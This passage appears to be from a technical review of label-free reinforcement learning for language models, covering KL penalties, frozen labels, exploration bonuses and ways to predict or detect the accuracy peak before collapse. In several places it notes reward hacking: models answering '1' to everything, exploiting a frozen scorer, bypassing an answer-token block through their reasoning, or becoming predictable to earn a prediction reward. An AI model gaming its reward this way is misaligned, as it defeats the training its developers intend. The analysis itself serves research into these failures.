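Lowering the learning rate mostly slows a run without changing its course. A KL penalty is meant to limit how far the model moves from a reference model, but at the strengths researchers have used in label-free training, it is too weak to matter. Freezing the labels has worked better. Rewarding variety can stop the model from becoming certain of its answers, but much of the gain in accuracy comes from that certainty.

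### A limit or a speed

Suppose the reference is the base model and never changes. The optimum under the penalty then multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) once, and sharpening stops there. If the answer starts with a share m₀ and should not pass a cap m_c, the penalty needs a strength of

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\ln\!\left[\dfrac{m_c/(1-m_c)}{m_0/(1-m_0)}\right]}$$

A majority answer that starts at 40 per cent stays at or below 80 per cent only if its odds grow by at most a factor of 6, from 2/3 to 4. This requires a KL coefficient β of at least 1/ln 6, or about 0.56. Typical values are 0.001 to 0.005. Even at 0.005, the odds can grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, so the penalty effectively does not limit the majority answer's share.

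If the reference moves with the model, as in the sharpening theorem, β affects only how fast the model sharpens. With β = 0.56 and the reference reset each time the model reaches the optimum, the share rises from 40 to 80 per cent, then to 96 and 99.3. Each round multiplies the odds by about 6. Resetting the reference every few hundred steps would therefore hold the model back only until the next reset, after which the odds could grow by another factor of 6.

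### How strong the penalty has to be

A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 is small compared with the reward. If the model goes from giving an answer 40 per cent of the time to always giving it, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92, so the penalty is 0.0046, while the average reward rises by 0.6. If the model switches to always giving an answer that the base model gave once in a thousand attempts, the penalty is still only 0.035. With a fixed reference model, the penalty is therefore lower for a consistent answer to each problem than for the same answer to every problem, but only by about 0.03 of a reward.

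These figures assume a plain policy gradient and a divergence measured on whole answers. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, but not the penalty, so the penalty has to be stronger. The usual KL term in GRPO also has a slightly different gradient from the exact divergence. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) derives that, on average, this term pulls each answer's probability back in proportion to its distance from the reference. The table applies both corrections to the same example, assuming a large vote.

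| β needed to stop a 40% answer at 80% | Plain policy gradient | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.56 | 1.40 |
| GRPO's usual KL term | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Solution length can change the scale much more. Programs compute the divergence token by token. If a program averages the divergence over a solution's tokens but does not average the reward term, β is in effect divided by the number of tokens. For a 1,000-token solution, a β of 0.005 acts like 0.000005. If the program averages both terms in the same way, the length cancels. The same β can therefore give a much stronger penalty in one code base than in another.

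### Experiments with weak penalties

He et al. tried a KL penalty at only one strength, β = 0.005. With majority voting, it gave small early gains, delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training more variable. They concluded that this was not worth the extra memory. The baseline for the 40-step delay is unclear, because the same default settings without a penalty stayed stable for a whole pass in their rollout-count experiments.

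The penalty had little effect with the other rewards, except that it slightly improved label accuracy with the two entropy rewards. He et al. report that it prevented collapse only with self-certainty, but training with self-certainty did not collapse within one pass even without a penalty.

They suggest that the model oscillates between the reward and the reference, and that a penalty designed for fixed rewards can't stabilise rewards that change with the model. A simpler explanation is that the penalty is too weak. The majority-vote reward never exceeds 1, however the votes change, so with a fixed reference, the optimal policy's KL divergence from that reference can't exceed 1/β. This limit is 200 at β = 0.005, which allows almost any behaviour, but less than 2 at β = 0.56.

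Other runs with weak penalties also failed. Shafayat and colleagues' main run collapsed with a KL coefficient of 0.001. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems, rewarding it for confidence. Its solutions shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer by step 100. When the reward was self-certainty, a coefficient of 0.005 moderately slowed the collapse but did not prevent it, so the exception in mathematics doesn't extend to code.

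*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) used the same coefficient, 0.005, to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics. When the model was rewarded for self-certainty alone or agreement alone, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell to zero within 340 steps. Combining the two rewards kept training stable until about step 240.

They then added a second penalty of 0.05 on only the 2 per cent of tokens whose updates reduce entropy most, such as already likely tokens in solutions with high advantages. At step 340 the model still had about 89 per cent of its peak accuracy. This penalty compares the model with the version that generated the current batch, so its reference moves, and in theory it should delay the model's drift rather than permanently limit it. It also does nothing on the first update from a batch, when the two versions are identical, so it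 can help only if training makes several updates per batch.

### Could a stronger penalty hold the peak?

No published label-free run seems to have used a fixed reference and a penalty near 0.5. The closest sweep is in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where a 1-billion-parameter model learned to write summaries and a separately trained reward model scored them. Stronger penalties kept the model closer to its reference but let it explore less. According to the paper, a KL penalty controls how far a model moves but not in which direction.

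The two-group example of sharpening gives an idea of what a strong penalty might do under majority voting. Without a penalty, accuracy in that example rises from 55.6 to 68.6 per cent and then falls to 60. Adding a fixed-reference penalty to the log-odds form of Ding's equation gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\big[(2p-1) - \beta(z-z_0)\big]$$

where z₀ is the starting log-odds of the correct answer. The table shows where this equation comes to rest. It is a calculation and not an experiment.

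| β | Correct where the majority is right | Correct where the majority is wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 13% | 60.9% |
| 0.56 | 83% | 41% | 66.4% |
| 1 | 68% | 48% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 63% | 49% | 57.3% |

A penalty of 0.56 preserves most of the peak because it affects the two groups differently. When the correct answer starts at 60 per cent, the votes favour it clearly enough to overcome the penalty for some time. The votes are nearly balanced when it starts at 49 per cent, so the penalty stops the wrong answer early. With three samples per vote, any β above 0.5 also outweighs the feedback that makes Ding's shared push grow at the start of training.

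But the penalty is useful only in a narrow range. At 0.4 it hardly helps, and at 1 it prevents most of the learning. The best value also depends on how slim the wrong majorities are, which nobody can measure without an answer key. Still, the calculation suggests that experiments at 0.005 are a poor test of what KL penalties can do.

### Freezing the labels

Shafayat and colleagues kept the labels fixed instead of restraining the model. Before training, they had Qwen2.5-Math-7B vote on every problem, and they used the winning answers as labels for the whole run. The model still wrote new solutions at each step. Training was much more stable than with labels from new votes during training, and accuracy was comparable.

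Freezing the labels removes the easiest way to cheat, because a model that answers 1 to everything earns a reward only on problems whose stored label is 1. Freezing also reverses the feedback in Ding's two-answer model. In the earlier example, a shift of 0.1 towards + grew. With frozen labels the shift shrinks, because the problems labelled − push the model towards − with a strength of 0.240, while those labelled + push it towards + with a strength of only 0.229.

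Freezing other parts of the process is less safe. When He and colleagues reused one batch of votes for 1,024 updates, they also reused the solutions, so the model kept training on text it no longer produced, and its accuracy collapsed. A model can also learn to exploit a frozen scorer, as in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, whereas with a stored answer it is rewarded only for matching.

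Frozen labels can't improve during training the way Zuo and colleagues' labels did on MATH-500. Had those labels been frozen at the start, they would have stayed wrong on about a third of the problems, and a model that learned them perfectly would repeat those mistakes. Freezing the labels also doesn't stop the model from sharpening on individual problems, so accuracy could in principle still peak and decline. However, the program takes the vote only once, so it can use a much larger sample, which removes errors due to chance but not errors where the model's most common answer is wrong.

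*Don't Peek at the Answer* proposes a more selective restraint, which blocks updates to the tokens inside the final answer box. The method still rewards agreement, but the model can increase its reward only by changing its reasoning. Training was stable on three models. On MATH-500, Qwen3-1.7B-Base reached 67.3 per cent, compared with 59.6 with majority voting and 68.3 with an answer key. For Qwen2.5-7B, the corresponding figures were 75.0, 71.0 and 75.1.

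For majority-vote runs that later collapsed, the scores come from the best checkpoint, so the method seems to have raised the peak as well as delayed the decline. But the method also changes the reward, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of blocking the answer tokens. The block can also be bypassed, because a model can state the answer it favours in its reasoning and then copy it into the box.

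### Three regimes of exploration

Hwang and Hwang analyse, one problem at a time, how strongly training has to encourage variety to keep a model from settling on one answer. They call any term that keeps probability spread over several answers "exploration", and they call a problem "collapsed" once a single answer has nearly all the probability. "Settled" is a clearer word here, because they mean complete sharpening, not a fall in accuracy.

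Suppose a problem has n possible answers, the leading one with a share M and the others with equal shares. In the simplest version, an answer's reward is its own share, which is the chance that another solution agrees with it. The reward raises the leading answer's score (the number the model converts into a probability) at a rate of M(1 − M)(nM − 1)/(n − 1). A pull of strength c towards equal shares lowers it at a rate of c(nM − 1)/n. The two cancel when

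$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side is 1/n when all shares are equal and reaches its maximum, n/(4(n − 1)), when M is one half. These values separate three regimes. With ten answers:

- If c is below 0.10, one answer always ends up dominant.
- If c is between 0.10 and 0.28, the outcome depends on the start. At 0.2, a leading share below about 24 per cent shrinks until all answers are equally likely, and a larger one moves towards 76 per cent.
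- If c is above 0.28, the model always ends up guessing at random.

In the middle range, a model that is already confident needs more exploration to keep it from settling on one answer, so less is needed early in training. The majority-vote reward pushes the model harder than this simple reward does and needs more exploration. With ten answers and 16 solutions per vote, its middle range runs from 0.36 to 0.77.

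Zuo and colleagues' scripts for the Qwen2.5-Math models include a KL penalty of 0.001, which is more than 300 times too weak by this measure. The comparison is rough because it assumes the reference model is equally likely to give every answer. Hwang and Hwang leave open the case where the reference favors some answers over others, as a real base model does.

### Why the place of a term matters

The learning rate doesn't move these boundaries if exploration is part of the same loss as the reward, because it multiplies both forces equally and can't change where they cancel. Hwang and Hwang prove this for exact gradients and show that raising the sampling temperature changes only how fast a problem settles.

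In a small network, the strength of exploration needed to prevent settling was about 0.30 at learning rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Applying the same exploration as a separate step with its own fixed learning rate changed the required strength to 0.095, 0.29 and 0.89, almost proportional to the main learning rate. The proof covers only the boundaries, and between them the learning rate and the optimiser can still affect the outcome.

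GRPO's division by the standard deviation does move the boundaries if it applies to the reward but not to exploration. A bonus for rare answers shows this clearly. If N_a of the G solutions give answer a, each of them earns an extra c_b × −log(N_a/G). Suppose all but one of the solutions agree. The lone dissenter's bonus is then larger than the others' by c_b × log(G − 1), while its majority-vote reward is smaller by 1. The update favours the dissenter if

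$$c_b > \frac{1}{\log(G-1)}$$

This threshold applies if the program adds the bonus to the reward before dividing. If it adds the bonus afterwards, the division has already enlarged the reward difference to G/√(G − 1), so the bonus has to be larger by the same factor. A model that hasn't settled yet needs a somewhat smaller bonus.

| Solutions per vote | Bonus added before the division | Added after, model not yet settled | Added after, model already settled |
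|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.51 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| 16 | 0.37 | 0.94 | 1.53 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 1.95 |

Hwang and Hwang tested the thresholds on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which answered ten-option questions with a single letter. Among runs that started without a settled answer, all those with a bonus of 0.8 times the predicted threshold settled on one, and none with a bonus of 1.18 to 1.25 times the threshold did. This held for votes of 8 to 64 solutions.

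### Variety at the cost of accuracy

Hwang and Hwang then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, with eight solutions per vote and full written reasoning. They chose the problems so that about half the initial majority answers were wrong. In the table, pass@1 is the accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@32 is the share of problems the model solves at least once in 32 attempts. A problem counts as settled if at least 95 per cent of the readable attempts give the same answer.

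| After 200 steps | Settled problems | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0% | 35.4% | 81.6% |
| No bonus | 73% | 48.1% | 56.1% |
| Bonus of 0.6, before the division | 1% | 36.5% | 71.0% |
| Bonus of 0.6, after the division | 72% | 48.7% | 57.2% |
| Bonus of 1.45, after the division | 13% | 40.4% | 70.8% |

The same bonus of 0.6 prevented settling when it was added before the division but had almost no effect when added after, as the theory predicts. Preventing settling kept more correct answers among the samples, but it removed nearly all of the gain in pass@1. Pass@32 was higher than without the bonus but still lower than before training.

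The extra correct answers are useful only if something can identify them. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps chose among 32 attempts, accuracy was 56.9 per cent with the bonus of 0.6 before the division, 52.6 per cent without a bonus, and 60.3 per cent for the untrained model. Majority voting may look unusually bad here because the way the problems were selected left so many wrong majorities to reinforce.

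Without a bonus, the model settled on most problems, but its accuracy didn't collapse. After 200 steps, pass@1 was still well above its starting value, and no run gave the same answer to every problem. Ding's digit-comparing network, by contrast, fell to chance accuracy even though its answers stayed balanced.

Preventing collapse and preserving peak accuracy are therefore different aims. Much of the early gain comes from the model settling on right answers, and exploration that treats all answers alike resists this as much as it resists settling on wrong ones. Hwang and Hwang prove that, on a single problem, such exploration never changes the ranking of the answers, so it can't turn a wrong majority into a right one. Keeping the gain while avoiding the loss requires either a signal that distinguishes right majorities from wrong ones, such as running code to check an answer, or a way to stop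 training at the right time.

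## Can the peak be predicted or recognised without labels?

Stopping near the peak would keep most of the gain from label-free training, but someone training without labels can't measure accuracy. Researchers have proposed several substitutes for it, which serve different purposes.

| Task | Best available method | Needs an answer key? |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a run will collapse | Forecast from the initial network (Ding) | No |
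| Rank models by how long they last | Model Collapse Step (He and colleagues) | Yes, to measure it |
| Name the peak step in advance | Apparently none | n/a |
| Recognise the peak | Small labelled validation set (Shafayat and colleagues) | Yes, for a few problems |

Recognising the peak is easier than predicting it, because it can be done after the peak has passed. If the program saves a checkpoint every few dozen steps, someone who notices a decline 100 steps after it began can return to the best checkpoint and lose only the computation done since then.

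### Forecasts from the initial network

In Ding's theory, collapse depends on how confident the model is on each problem and how strongly training on one problem changes its answers to the others. Both can be measured before label-free training starts, without an answer key. Ding measured them on the small digit-comparing Transformers and put them into the simulation with a shared direction, using the same training settings as the real runs. The forecast was the share of 24 simulated runs that collapsed, and Ding did not adjust it to fit the real outcomes.

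Ding tested 22 combinations of network, temperature and added shared direction, training each with seven sizes of training set and six runs per size, for a total of 154 cases and 924 runs. A forecast counted as correct if it and the share of the six runs that collapsed were both above or both below 50 per cent. The forecasts were correct in 71 per cent of cases, but always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73 per cent.

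The forecast did better at ranking runs by risk. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This means that when a collapsed run was paired at random with a stable one, the collapsed run had the higher forecast about 87 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

Much of that score comes from an easy distinction between network designs. Of the 267 runs that stayed stable, 168 used networks built without a shared direction, and none of those networks collapsed. A rule that predicted collapse for every network except those would score 0.81 and be correct in about 90 per cent of cases. Ordinary language models are not built this way, so the results for the standard networks are more relevant. For those networks, the forecast was correct in 67 per cent of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 81 per cent.

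In 43 of the 44 wrong forecasts, the network collapsed when it had been forecast to stay stable. The average forecast was a 46 per cent chance of collapse, but 71 per cent of runs collapsed.

The forecast failed most clearly for the most confident standard network. The predicted amplification was zero to three decimal places, because almost none of the network's problems started in the confidence range where a shared push can grow, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. In some other networks, the forecast failed partly because the couplings changed during training. In one, the effect of an update on a problem's own answer grew 28-fold during the first pass. But the couplings changed little in the standard networks, so this doesn't explain the 17 collapses. Ding suggests that other shared directions may have contributed.

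A forecast like this can flag a risky run but can't show that a run is safe, and Ding recommends it only for screening. It predicts whether a run will collapse but not when, and Ding did not test it on a pretrained language model.

Hwang and colleagues instead forecast the outcome for each question. Their formula uses the model's starting probabilities and a measurement of how updates to one answer affect the others to calculate the probability that each of the two leading answers will win. The forecasts matched the results in runs where a check before training had indicated that the two leading answers would stay ahead of the rest.

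Without labels, this can be used to predict which answer the model is likely to settle on, but not whether that answer is right. Adding up the forecasts over a training set would therefore predict how often the model's answers will agree with each other, not how accurate they will be.

### Model Collapse Step

He et al. deliberately train a model on majority-vote rewards until it collapses. They call the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent the Model Collapse Step.

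The measure was designed for choosing a base model to train with an answer key. The reliable way to find out which candidate will gain most is to train them all, which takes a lot of compute. Pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, is an indicator that takes less compute, but it works badly on multiple-choice questions, where any model will eventually guess right.

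The researchers measured how much one pass of answer-key training on DAPO improved the AIME 2024 accuracy of seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. They compared each model's gain with its Model Collapse Step and with the difference between its pass@256 and pass@1 before training. Models that collapsed later gained more, and the collapse step predicted the gain better than the pass@256 and pass@1 difference did.

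To save time, they then made the models collapse sooner by splitting each batch into mini-batches of one problem. With eight solutions per problem, the seven models collapsed at steps 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195. The ranking stayed roughly the same with mini-batches of 1, 8 or 64 problems and with 8, 16 or 32 solutions per problem.

Three of these models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted at least 112 steps, so a correlation across all seven could come mostly from the gap between the two groups. The three early collapses happened within eight steps of each other, and repeating the experiment might well change their order. The indicator may separate good base models from poor ones but be unable to rank similar ones.

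The seven short runs took a total of 662 steps. He et al. estimate that these runs required 1.19 billion tokens, and that a pass of answer-key training with every model would require 6.66 billion, or 5.6 times as many. The estimate assumes 32 problems per step, but their default is 64, and a mini-batch of 64 needs a batch at least that large. If the short runs also used 64 problems per step, answer-key training would require 2.8 times as many tokens.

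The Model Collapse Step comes too late to identify the peak. He et al. write that it captures the point where sharpening turns from beneficial to harmful, but it occurs only once reward accuracy is so low that nearly every vote is wrong. Accuracy has usually started to decline well before then.

They also suggest that short diagnostic runs could help decide when to stop a longer one. This would work if accuracy always peaked at about the same fraction of the way to collapse. They don't test this, and one of their results gives reason to doubt it. When they trained on 32 problems where the majority answer was wrong, every vote ended up wrong while accuracy on other problems was still above its starting value.

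Measuring the Model Collapse Step also requires an answer key, although the paper lists it as needing none. The training uses only votes, but the paper's formula for reward accuracy includes the reward that the key would give each solution. In their slides for the ICLR 2026 conference, He and colleagues repeat the claims about accuracy and efficiency but not the claim that no labels are needed.

This hardly matters for the intended use, since anyone choosing a model for answer-key training has an answer key. Someone without one would have to define collapse by something they can observe, such as the step at which most problems get the same majority answer. That indicator would need its own test against the gains from answer-key training.

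### One run with three answer keys

No method that uses only a model's outputs can find the peak in every case. We can see why by changing only the answer key in the earlier two-group example of sharpening. The model's leading answer starts with a clear majority (60 per cent) on 60 per cent of the problems and a narrow majority (51 per cent) on the rest. The table shows accuracy under three possible keys, calculated from Ding's sharpening equation. Agreement is the average probability of the leading answer.

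| Time t | Agreement | Accuracy if only the narrow majorities are wrong | Accuracy if all majorities are right | Accuracy if only the clear majorities are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.4% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 64.2% | 66.9% | 35.8% |
| 19.5 | 77.3% | 68.6% | 77.3% | 31.4% |
| 30 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 87.4% | 35.0% |
| 50 | 95.8% | 60.5% | 95.8% | 39.5% |
| Limit | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 40.0% |

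Training should stop at 19.5 with the first key, continue indefinitely with the second, and never start with the third. The model, its solutions, the votes and the updates are the same in all three cases, as are the entropy, the KL divergence and anything else a program could compute without the key. Any stopping rule based on these quantities would therefore stop at the same time in all three cases and be wrong in at least two.

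Wang and colleagues similarly note that a wrong answer can look highly reliable when it wins a single vote by a decisive majority. Agreement shows how confident the model is, and a model can be equally confident in right and wrong answers.

The same argument applies to predicting the peak step. Someone could measure the model's starting confidence on each problem and how quickly the model sharpens without labels, but the peak step also depends on which majority answers are wrong, and identifying those requires labels.

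In practice, some answer keys are much more likely than others. If a model's frequent answers have usually been right on one type of problem, a stopping rule tuned on those problems may work on similar ones. Some outputs are wrong under any plausible key. For example, the 17,398 problems in DAPO do not all have the answer 1, so a model that always gives that answer has clearly failed. Unlabelled signals can therefore reveal some failures, but their practical value depends on how early they do so and how often they raise false alarms.

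### Reward, KL divergence and repeated answers

In the main run of Shafayat and colleagues, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped when accuracy began to fall. Neither measurement requires labels, and a jump at that moment would come early enough for researchers to go back to a good checkpoint.

But the reward alone would be an unreliable warning. When the researchers trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the reward also approached its maximum, but accuracy stayed high. The reward can miss a failure too. In Wang and colleagues' failed run on AIME 2025, agreement rose steadily, without a jump, although the model was almost never right at any stage, so accuracy had no peak to detect.

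A KL alarm would need a threshold, which would probably be hard to set. In the only available comparison, from He and colleagues' dataset-size experiment, the divergence was only about twice as high in a run that collapsed as in a stable one. The right threshold probably also depends on the model, the learning rate and how the program averages the divergence over tokens.

Some rewards other than majority voting make solutions very short or repetitive, which is easy to spot by reading a few outputs or tracking their length. Majority voting produces no such early sign.

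Counting repeated answers across problems might work better for majority voting. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 40 to 35 per cent because it has started to answer 1 regardless of the question. If this affects easy and hard problems equally, the model must be doing it on about an eighth of them. A batch of 64 problems would then contain about eight extra answers of 1, which would stand out among integer answers that normally vary widely.

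Such a count would miss a decline caused by wrong majorities growing on separate problems, as in the two-group example. It would also have missed the failure of Ding's Transformer with a bonus for balanced answers, whose accuracy fell to chance while it still gave both answers equally often. For language models, nobody seems to have measured how soon repeated answers appear after the peak.

### Warnings from other kinds of reinforcement learning

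Practitioners of ordinary reinforcement learning also watch for early signs of failure. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends tracking entropy per token, the spread of rewards within each group of solutions, KL divergence and gradient size. According to the guide, most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the problem is visible in the reward. It describes entropy as the most predictive signal, with a steady fall from about 0.4 to below 0.05 meaning that the model's outputs are about to lose their variety.

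These lead times don't apply to label-free training, where the reward rises to its maximum without ever collapsing. Successful majority-vote training also normally produces low entropy and a small spread of rewards. The spread falls to zero as the model settles on an answer, whether right or wrong.

For agents that use tools, the guide also recommends watching for outputs that a program can't parse. That check would have missed the collapsed outputs in Shafayat and colleagues' run, because they were incoherent but still ended in a boxed answer that a program could parse.

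*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) measures how similar a model's solutions to a problem have become, using what it calls the Mirrored Entanglement Index:

$$\text{MEI} = \frac{\left\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\right\rVert^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\lVert v_i\rVert^2}$$

G is the number of solutions, and the vector v_i is the gradient of solution i's log-probability with respect to the model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. The index is close to 1 if the vectors point in unrelated directions and equals G if they are all identical.

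The paper set its alarm threshold at 1.013, a three-standard-deviation limit based on measurements of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B taken before the experiment's reinforcement learning began. The index crossed this threshold early in GRPO training, before its final surge and the collapse in accuracy.

An early warning is of limited use for finding the peak, since accuracy may still rise a long way after it. The paper studies training with verifiable rewards and attributes collapse in that setting to the model concentrating on a single strategy. With majority voting, solutions become more alike both on problems the model gets right and on those it gets wrong, so the index could also rise in a healthy run.

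*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports lead times and a count of false alarms. Its experiments used GRPO to train agents with a reward for prediction, which an agent can earn by becoming more predictable instead of better at its task. Majority voting has a similar weakness, because a model can earn the reward by becoming more consistent.

The paper's warning rule triggers when entropy has declined, the prediction score is at least 0.95, and length is at least 95 per cent of a set limit. The researchers chose the thresholds using four collapsed runs and then kept them fixed. On three other runs that collapsed, the rule gave warnings 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. It raised at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

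This is a better test than choosing a threshold after seeing the results, but the sample is small. Three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37 per cent, and one false alarm in eleven with a false-alarm rate as high as 36 per cent (each at the 95 per cent confidence level). The lead times are also measured back from the collapse, not from the peak. Performance in some of these runs rose before it fell, so a warning 13 steps before collapse may have come well after the peak. The length condition reflects how these agents fail, so a rule for majority voting would need different conditions.

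### When correct answers disappear

Average accuracy can start to drop when correct answers become rare on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* argues that earlier remedies treat a wrong label as a fixed property of a problem and don't account for labels getting worse during training. In its runs, the correct answer initially won most votes on many of the problems that ended up wrong.

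Without an answer key, a wrong answer replacing a right one as the majority looks the same as the reverse. In both cases, the paper's flip rate, which tracks how often the majority answer changes, would rise while the two answers have similar numbers of votes and fall once one is clearly ahead. A high flip rate can therefore show that the majority answer to a problem is still unsettled, but not whether it will end up right.

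Any intervention has to come while the correct answer still appears among the samples. An answer whose probability has fallen to 5 per cent is missing from 66 per cent of groups of eight solutions, and at 1 per cent it is missing from 92 per cent. When the correct answer is missing, even rewards based on an answer key can't reinforce it, and under GRPO the problem contributes no update from its reward. Going back to an earlier checkpoint would restore the lost answers, but knowing that they were correct would require labels or some other way to check answers.

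### An entropy diagnostic that needs the outcome

Zhang, Cheng and Chu compared how uncertainty changes in successful and failed runs. Their diagnostic works in three steps:

1. Every five training steps, they recorded the entropy of each token in the model's answers to a validation set.
2. They grouped the tokens by how their entropy changed over the run. The low-entropy group contained mostly digits, operators and formatting, the medium group words such as "let" and "therefore", and the high group words such as "perhaps" and "maybe".
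3. They used the average entropy of each group as a coordinate, which turned each run into a path through three-dimensional space. They then calculated the volume of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains the path.

Qwen3-8B improved when rewarded for short solutions, and its path stayed within a compact region. When rewarded for long solutions, the same model collapsed, and its path had a volume of only 0.006. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also collapsed under an entropy reward, but its path had a volume of 8.125. A failed run can therefore have a very small or very large volume, and the paper interprets success as lying in between.

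The diagnostic can't recognise a peak as it happens, because the researchers used accuracy to decide where each run's path ends. They cut successful runs at their highest validation accuracy and failed runs at the point where accuracy reached zero. The choice of cutoff affects the result, because adding points to a convex hull can enlarge it but never shrink it.

The paper reports that all its label-free methods eventually collapsed on the validation set. The successful runs may therefore look orderly partly because their paths stop before the collapse. A fairer test would continue these runs past the peak and check whether the volume changes there. It would also need to include the majority-vote reward, which the study did not use.

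The paper's headline scores depend on labels in the same way. For every method that improved on the base model, Zhang, Cheng and Chu tested the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. These scores show how good a label-free run can get, but someone without labels would not know which checkpoint to keep.

### Stopping with a few labels

The only direct evidence that a method can locate the peak comes from Shafayat and colleagues, who used a small number of labels. They held out 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems with known answers, and measured accuracy on them during training. The checkpoint that did best on these problems was also close to the best on the other test sets. They conclude that they could have used any of the sets to choose the stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all of them.

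With 32 attempts at each of the 174 validation problems, random variation between attempts gives a standard error of at most 0.7 percentage points, so a fall of two or three points between checkpoints would usually be visible. With 30 problems, the standard error could be as high as 1.6 points. Accuracy changes slowly near the peak, so the exact peak step would be hard to identify, but choosing a checkpoint a little too early or too late would reduce accuracy only slightly.

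The extra computation is moderate. Those attempts add up to 5,568 solutions, about as many as Shafayat and colleagues sampled in 11 training steps, so testing every 50 steps would add about 22 per cent to the sampling. Fewer attempts per problem would reduce the extra sampling but make the measurements noisier.

The labels have to come from problems that are outside the training set, because accuracy on the training problems can move differently, and that resemble the problems the model will be used for. Shafayat and colleagues' sets all consist of competition mathematics, so the agreement between them doesn't show that a mathematics set could find the peak for science questions, for example. It also doesn't show that another run would peak at the same step. In Ding's simulations near the critical number of problems, whether otherwise identical runs collapsed depended only on chance, so it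 is safer to monitor each run than to reuse a stopping point from an earlier one.

This method is hardest to use on problems that nobody can yet solve, where label-free training would be most valuable. One could instead validate on easier problems with known answers. If accuracy on the hard problems falls because the model is drifting towards one answer for everything, it should fall on the easier problems too. But accuracy on the easier problems could keep rising after the peak on the hard ones if the cause is that wrong majorities are growing on the hard ones.
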